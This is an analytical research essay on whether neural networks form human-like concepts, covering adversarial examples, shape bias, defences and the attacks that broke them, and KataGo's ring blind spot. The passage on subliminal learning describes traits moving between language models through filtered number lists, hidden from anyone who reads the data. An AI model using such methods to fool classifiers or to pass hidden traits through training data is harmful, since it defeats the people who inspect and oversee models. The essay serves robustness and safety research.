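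For comparison, Salvatore and his co-authors applied both methods to ordinary photographs of each class.

| Network and pictures | Dimensions available | Network's set: participation ratio | Network's set: neighbour method | Photographs: participation ratio | Photographs: neighbour method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 | about 10 | 20–24 |
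| Most robust classifiers, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 250 | about 150 or more | about 10 | 20–24 |
| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | not measured | about 20 | not measured |
| CLIP, rooms and other scenes | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 | about 20 | about 45 |

A gap in dimension matters because each extra dimension multiplies the number of different pictures a set can hold. Suppose each dimension allows just two noticeably different settings. A set with 10 dimensions then contains 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, different pictures, and one with 250 dimensions contains 2²⁴⁰ (about 10⁷²) times as many. If the photographs represent everything people would call a cat, then nearly all the pictures in the network's set are ones people would not call a cat. Salvatore and colleagues call this exponential misalignment.

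They also use it to explain adversarial examples. A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to almost any picture, so a small change is enough to move the picture into the set. Across 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional sets, which lay farther from random starting points.

In their simplified model, the network's set is a solid ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D. When d is fairly small, the expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is about

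(D − d) / 6

With D = 3,072, this is about 510 for 10 dimensions and 470 for 250. By this formula, the most robust networks already have nearly all the distance they could gain from a lower dimension. Yet one of the best networks in the comparison still failed on about 29% of attacked pictures. So either the simplified model leaves out something important, or high dimension is only part of the reason attacks succeed.

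### How good is the human estimate?

The comparison is weakest on the human side. No people took part, and the figure of 10 or 20 dimensions describes photographs collected for a dataset, but people recognise cats in many other pictures, including drawings, cartoons and damaged prints.

Faint static is a more serious problem, because a photograph of a cat with a little static added is still plainly a cat, and static can vary in all 3,072 directions. Strictly speaking, the human set therefore also has 3,072 dimensions, and the neighbour method would not give an estimate of 20 if the sample included enough such pictures.

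The participation ratio is less sensitive to this. For example, if photographs vary equally in 10 directions, with a variance of 18 in each, adding static with a standard deviation of 0.05 (about 13 of the 255 steps) raises the ratio only from 10 to about 10.9. A large gap would remain by this measure, although drawings and other styles might raise the figure for humans further.

The two samples also came about in different ways. The search for a network's "cats" began with static and stopped as soon as the probability passed 0.9. For a standard network, a small change is enough to reach that point, so its sample is mostly the original static, which varies in every direction. The same network would also classify many ordinary cat photographs as cats, and a sample of those would have a ratio of about 10. The high ratio shows that the set includes a vast region of static, but it doesn't describe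 a typical member, because the ratio depends on how the images are sampled.

Robust networks are usually only 60–70% confident about test photographs that they classify correctly, while standard networks are often at least 95% confident. A confidence threshold of 0.9 therefore excludes many ordinary photographs from a robust network's set and selects unusually extreme pictures. This may explain some of the link between robustness and low dimension.

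A control experiment with CLIP also makes the results harder to interpret as evidence about particular concepts. When the researchers replaced descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom" with a meaningless string of letters, the resulting set had about the same dimension as the sets for real scenes. The measurement therefore seems to reflect CLIP's general response to unnatural pictures more than its concept of a bedroom.

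Samples from a standard network's "cat" set look like static to people, yet the network is over 90% confident that they are cats. This finding doesn't depend on an estimate of the human set. For the most robust networks, a few classes with especially low dimension gave recognisable samples. Samples from one network showed a horse, a dog and a deer, and came from sets with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. Another network resisted attacks on 43% of pictures, but its samples were unrecognisable and its ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016.

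Even in the robust networks, the main directions of variation matched those of photographs only slightly better than chance. So a category can shrink towards the size of the human one without taking the same shape. These measurements are strong evidence for the third step of the argument for alien concepts, that a network's categories contain pictures people would reject. However, a CIFAR-10 classifier cannot answer "none of these", so it must put every picture in one of its ten categories.

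### Are more human-like networks more robust?

If robustness came from seeing as people do, networks that resemble people in other ways should also resist attacks better. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, compared 118 vision models on 106 tests from Brain-Score, a collection of benchmarks for comparing models with biological vision. The tests compare a model's internal activity with recordings from primate brains, compare its behaviour with that of people, or measure its accuracy on distorted and unusual pictures. The researchers then attacked each model with AutoAttack, using changes of a quarter, a half and one step on the 255-step scale of pixel values.

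On average, the connection was weak. Similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the differences in robustness between models. Similarity to human behaviour explained 7.1% under the weakest attack and had no statistically significant relationship with robustness under the stronger ones. Accuracy on the difficult pictures explained up to 27%.

Some individual tests predicted robustness much better, especially tests of texture and shape. These included tests of whether a model classifies by shape when the two conflict, as in a picture with the outline of one object and the surface of another. But on many of the behavioural tests, models that behaved more like humans tended to be less robust under the two stronger attacks.

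A model can apparently resemble human vision in some ways but not others. A network can make human-like choices on ordinary pictures and still be fragile, and we can infer little about the rest of a network's behaviour from its robustness. The link between robustness and shape and texture is less certain. Among 106 tests, a few will correlate with robustness by chance, although chance is a less likely explanation here because the best predictors measured related things. Hoak and colleagues also chose very small changes so that the models' scores would spread out. Their correlations may not hold for attacks of 8 steps, the usual limit for CIFAR-10, or for models trained to resist attacks.

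## Does the gap shrink in larger models, and does it appear outside vision?

Most experiments so far used networks that are small by current standards, and nearly all involved images. If networks rely on invisible patterns because they are too weak to do better, as Olah's valley suggests, larger ones should rely on them less. If networks divide up the world differently from people, the gap may not shrink with size, and similar mismatches should appear in systems that don't process images. On the convergent view, the outcome should depend on design and training.

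### Shape, texture and size

People recognise objects mainly by shape. To find out what a network goes by, researchers use pictures in which the two cues conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The standard collection has 1,280 pictures in 16 classes, and researchers leave out the 80 in which both cues belong to the same class. Shape bias is the proportion of shape answers among those that name either cue:

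shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People have a shape bias of 96%, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has a shape bias of 22%. The formula counts only answers that name the shape or the texture, so a high score does not mean that a network classifies the pictures accurately. A classifier that named the shape in 30% of the pictures, the texture in 2%, and neither in the other 68% would have a shape bias of 94%.

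Readers of *Ironing Out the Squiggles* argued about whether this gap closes as models grow. Wei Dai wrote that networks put too much weight on fine detail. Another reader replied that large models do not, citing ViT-22B, the model described in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023). Dai quoted its record shape bias of 87% but suspected that researchers had achieved it partly by tailoring architectures and training to this benchmark, as well as by making models larger. Dai also worried that the improvement had taken so long, because if the first very powerful AI systems learned slightly wrong values for a similar reason, a solution ten years later might be no use.

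The other reader answered that people had predicted the rise in shape bias long before anyone ran such an expensive test. A model with 20 billion parameters also needs an enormous collection of pictures. With only 10 million, it would have 2,000 parameters for each picture and would probably just memorise them. By comparison, a person awake for 12 hours a day would see nearly 9.5 billion frames in ten years, at 60 frames a second.

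Dai's question is hard to answer because the models with higher scores differ from the ResNet-50 in several ways at once. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that vision transformers favour shape more than convolutional networks do, and that training on images and captions together strengthens this preference in transformers but not in convolutional networks.

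Their own study tested vision-language models, in which an image encoder processes the picture and a language model answers questions about it. When these models chose from a list of classes, their shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%. CLIP, the encoder in many of them, had a shape bias of about 60% on its own. A larger language model did not reliably increase shape bias. Three versions of LLaVA-NeXT used the same encoder with language models of 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters, and their shape bias was 0.2, 2.7 and 3.9 points below the encoder's. But in the older LLaVA v1.5, the larger of two versions had the higher shape bias.

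Gavrikov and colleagues also moved one model's shape bias between 49% and 72% by rewording the question, with little effect on its accuracy. The encoder's output contained both cues, and the language model tended to suppress one. A model that answers "elephant" may therefore have detected the cat as well. Shape bias measures which cue determines the answer, so a low score does not mean that the network lacks the human category.

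A high shape bias does not make a model robust either. The reader who cited ViT-22B accepted that such models still have adversarial examples, and expected only that the examples would look less strange.

Robustness has improved slowly since Mądry and his co-authors reached 46% on CIFAR-10 in 2017. The RobustBench leaderboard ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, with changes of up to 8 of the 255 steps per pixel value. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) reports that the best entries at the time kept 73.71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Images in both datasets are only 32 pixels across. The dimension measurements of March 2026 included a network with about the same accuracy under attack as the best CIFAR-10 entry.

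Altered pictures have also misled vision-language models. Fort and Lakshminarayanan fooled commercial models of the GPT-4 generation with pictures they made without access to the models' internals. Those models are now old, so the result is only weak evidence of how easily the same method would fool current ones.

### A classifier that sees four resolutions at once

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tried to make a classifier robust by changing how it takes in a picture. Human eyes constantly jitter, and we see objects from many distances, whereas a classifier usually gets one still image. Their classifier receives each picture at four resolutions, 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across. Each copy is slightly shifted and recoloured, with some random noise added.

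The classifier also uses the network's intermediate layers. To see how an attack affects these layers, the researchers trained a simple classifier on each layer of an ordinary 152-layer network and then attacked the network's final answer. When the network called a dog a car, the classifiers on most layers still identified a dog, and only those on the last few layers switched to car. Attacks on early or middle layers also had little effect on the other layers. So even when an ordinary network gives an absurd answer, it can still contain the right one in a form that a simple classifier can read.

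The new classifier uses this by combining the layers' scores so that no single layer can dominate. Suppose five layers all give "dog" a score of 0. Four of them give "car" −5, but an attack has raised the fifth layer's score to 30. The average score for "car" is then 2, which beats "dog", but the middle score is still −5. The actual rule first rescales the scores and then uses the middle or third-highest one for each class.

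Without adversarial training, the best version reached about 72% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. Searching for changes that raised the score of a class produced recognisable pictures of that class. The researchers proposed that a model will be robust if the attacks on it typically make sense to people.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that most of this robustness was an illusion. The random noise and the rule for combining layers made the gradient a poor guide to nearby adversarial examples, which existed all the same. They therefore built their attack on a copy of the model that simply averaged the layers' answers, and averaged the gradient over many random versions of each picture. Then they tried the altered pictures on the real model. Each step lowered its accuracy:

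| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Built on the averaging copy | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradient averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a second attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The group measured these figures on 100 test pictures, using models it trained with the published code. It did not test the original paper's largest ensembles, whose trained models and training code were not public.

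The original version of the evaluation, by Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr, reported accuracy near zero, but a bug had let the changes accumulate over as many as 20 rounds, for up to 160 steps instead of 8. Fort (2025) documented the bug in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, and the group corrected it. The table gives the corrected results.

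Fort also measured a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the classifier, and showed a lecture audience two pictures that had fooled it. Given a short list of classes, the audience chose "road" for a picture of a house and "mountain" for a picture of a sea, as the model had. Dujmović and colleagues had already shown how much the choice of pictures and answer options can affect such results, so two pictures are weak evidence that people and the model generally make the same mistakes.

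The 2026 post on convergent abstractions cites this classifier as a network that only recognisable changes can still fool. That claim does not hold under the corrected evaluation, where some successful attacks added a pattern that resembled the new class, such as a dog added to a cat, but others did not. A narrower result still holds, that training on several resolutions gives a network recognisable gradients. Supporters of natural or convergent abstractions can cite this result, but not as evidence that the boundaries of the network's categories match ours.

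Zhang and colleagues also stress that recognisable gradients do not prove that a model is robust. This model has recognisable gradients but very little robustness, as did an earlier defence called ME-Net.

### Rings of stones in Go

Outside vision, it is often unclear which changes should leave the right answer the same. Readers of Davis's essay discussed a function that predicts whether a business plan will make a profit. One thought that many such categories have no smooth boundary, because a tiny change to a plan can completely change the outcome. Another replied that a correct function still exists, and that if a network learns it badly, the cause is current training methods.

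The board game Go avoids this uncertainty because its rules determine the right answer. Connected stones of one colour form a group, which is captured when there are no empty points left next to it. The program KataGo plays far better than any person, but it misjudges groups that form a closed ring, treating them as safe while an opponent surrounds them. Even amateurs can learn to beat it this way.

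In a forum discussion of these defeats, one participant guessed, without direct evidence, that KataGo had learned a shortcut for counting a group's liberties, the empty points next to it. The correct method counts each liberty once. The shortcut would move from stone to stone, adding up liberties and never stepping straight back, which needs less memory because it keeps no record of where it has been. This works on a group shaped like a branch, but on a ring it returns to the start and counts the same liberties again, so three liberties would seem to be six after two rounds. Large rings are rare in ordinary games, so training would do little to favor the correct method.

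Another participant thought the case was strong evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis. They argued that liberties are a clear concept in a game with simple rules, so they should be natural if any concept is. If a learner can just as easily settle on a slightly corrupted version, it makes little sense to call the original natural. A third participant replied that KataGo had almost learned the natural abstraction and that training for robustness would probably bring it closer.

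In one way, KataGo's error is more serious than GoogLeNet's error about the panda. Ilyas and his co-authors could argue that GoogLeNet's label for the panda is wrong only by a human standard, but KataGo loses the game, which is a failure by the standard it was trained on. KataGo also uses its concept of a safe group to choose moves, whereas a classifier only assigns labels.

Still, the corrupted concept is not very alien. If the guess is right, a person can understand it in a few minutes, and programmers make the same mistake when they forget to mark the places a search has already visited. It is more like the slightly stretched spheres of Gilmer et al. than a hidden pattern that predicts the label. It therefore supports Yudkowsky's prediction of squiggles better than it supports the claim that networks divide up the world in ways we could not follow.

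Retraining has helped only partly. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three remedies: training KataGo on positions with such rings, putting it through repeated rounds of adversarial training, and replacing its convolutional network with a vision transformer. Some of these versions withstood the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, mostly with variations on the same ring. This favours Yudkowsky's side of the 2018 disagreement, although Christiano's guess was about what would happen with enough capacity and data, and nobody knows how much is enough for Go.

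### Traits hidden in numbers

Training data for language models can carry information that people do not notice. Cloud and colleagues (2025) call this subliminal learning. They gave one model, the teacher, a trait such as a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. After removing anything that referred to the trait, they trained a second model, the student, on the lists. The student's preference for owls also grew stronger, but only if the teacher and student had the same or closely related starting points.

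A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose that teacher and student begin with the same parameters, and that a small change Δ gives the teacher its trait. Let J be the matrix that describes how a model's outputs on the number lists respond to small changes in its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If training reduces the squared difference, one small step of size η changes the student's parameters by

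η · JᵀJΔ

To find out whether this takes the student towards the teacher, multiply it by the direction Δ:

Δ · (η · JᵀJΔ) = η · ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, so to a first approximation, imitating the teacher on any subject moves the student towards the teacher's parameters or leaves it no farther away, and the student can pick up the trait. If the student starts from different parameters than the teacher, its outputs depend on its parameters in a different way, and the result can be positive or negative. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind for a single small step.

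Both here and in the MIT experiments, a network learns something from data in which people see nothing relevant. In the MIT experiments, a network of a different design could learn from the altered photographs and then recognise ordinary frogs, so the invisible changes contained information about frogs. The number lists, however, contain no information about owls that an unrelated model can use. They reflect how one family of models is arranged internally.

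In this respect, subliminal learning is closer to the adversarial examples that Nakkiran built to fool a single network. It also resembles a result by Stevinson and colleagues, in which artificial networks rarely shared adversarial examples when they had different random initializations and the inputs were unrelated.

Subliminal learning is weak evidence of alien concepts, because a fondness for owls is an ordinary trait, even if it spreads in a strange way. The result still matters for safety, because it shows that reading a model's training data does not always reveal what the model will learn.

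### Do models converge on one picture of the world?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that large models are becoming more alike. As vision models and language models grow, the similarities they assign to pairs of things increasingly match, even though one kind learns from pictures and the other from text. The researchers suggest that both are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, an idea they call the Platonic representation hypothesis. If they are right, a network's concepts come largely from the world, as supporters of natural abstractions believe.

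Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) describes the main test by Huh and colleagues, who gave pictures from Wikipedia to five vision models and the pictures' captions to 11 language models. The more capable the models were, the more alike their representations were.

One way to measure how similarly a vision model and a language model represent data is to compare neighbours. For each picture, this method finds the ten others that the vision model represents most similarly. It then finds the ten captions nearest to that picture's caption in the language model, and counts how many belong to those ten pictures. With 1,024 picture-caption pairs, chance would give an overlap of about 1%. Other measures compare the whole arrangement of the data.

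Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that similarity scores comparing the whole arrangement of two models' representations tend to rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. If each representation contains d numbers and the test uses n inputs, the score for unrelated models grows roughly in proportion to d/n. In the comparisons they re-examined, d was up to eight times n. Depth inflates scores further because researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, and more layers give more opportunities for a chance match.

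To correct for this, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and recalculated the score many times. They took the level τ that shuffled data exceed only about 5% of the time, and rescaled the real score s:

corrected score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ

For example, a score of 0.60 looks impressive, but if shuffled captions often reach 0.55, the corrected score is only 0.11.

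Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. When they measured similarity across the whole arrangement with a common method, its correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When they measured the overlap between neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. More capable models matched better on which things are close together, but not on how close they are. The group calls this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis and describes it as a refinement of the Platonic one. The group found the same pattern with video.

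Later papers have narrowed the claim further. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that as the test requires more exact matches in similarity, agreement decreases and the advantage of more capable models shrinks. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) cites Koepke and colleagues' finding that the overlap falls sharply on larger sets of pictures if the number of neighbours stays fixed, but holds steady if that number grows in proportion to the set.

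This suggests that the models agree mainly about broad groups. With only 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest to a terrier may be most of the other dogs. A million pictures may include thousands of dogs, so the models would have to agree on which ten are nearest. Adversarial examples depend on much finer differences, so models could share these broad groups and still misclassify a slightly altered copy of almost every photograph.

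*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* offers better evidence about why models converge. Core Francisco Park trained small models on questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them, without giving the models the cities' coordinates. Models trained on different single tasks arranged the cities very differently. Models trained on several tasks arranged them more similarly, even when they had no task in common.

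This supports the view that a system forced to predict many things will find the structure behind them. But all of Park's tasks were about the geometry of a single map, and nobody has shown that a similar map exists behind concepts such as goodness.

### From agreement between models to agreement with people

When an adversarial example transfers, different models can give it the same label even though humans would give it another. Agreement between models is weaker evidence that their concepts are human the more often models with non-human concepts would also agree.

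Suppose we think it equally likely that two networks both have a human-like concept or that neither does, and that they always agree if both have it. If networks without the concept would agree only 10% of the time, then finding that they agree raises the probability that both have it to

1 / (1 + 0.1) ≈ 91%

But if similar data and training would lead networks to the same odd cues 90% of the time, the probability rises only to 1 / 1.9, or about 53%. The MIT experiments suggest that classifiers trained on the same labels often share such cues. Agreement between networks trained in different ways is better evidence, because Li and his colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred poorly between them.

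Vision models and language models are very different kinds of network. Phillip Isola, who worked with Huh, told Quanta Magazine that they agree because "they're both shadows of the same world". But both also learn from data made by people, who took the photographs and wrote the captions. The computer scientist Alexei Efros objects that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contained much the same information by design, while most of what we encounter doesn't translate so well between images and words. His example is that people go to an art museum instead of just reading the catalogue.

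Non-robust features are an extreme example of what captions leave out, because people cannot see them. Comparing pictures with captions therefore tests models mainly on what people notice. Gröger told EPFL that models may still differ considerably in how they represent the world as a whole, and that this matters for alignment.

Researchers could include altered photographs in the same comparison. Suppose an attack on one vision model makes it represent a picture of a dog as similar to pictures of frogs, and the same happens in other vision models, including ones trained without labels. If the language models still place the picture's caption near captions about other dogs, the vision models' representations of the picture would match each other but conflict with both the caption and the judgment of the person who wrote it.
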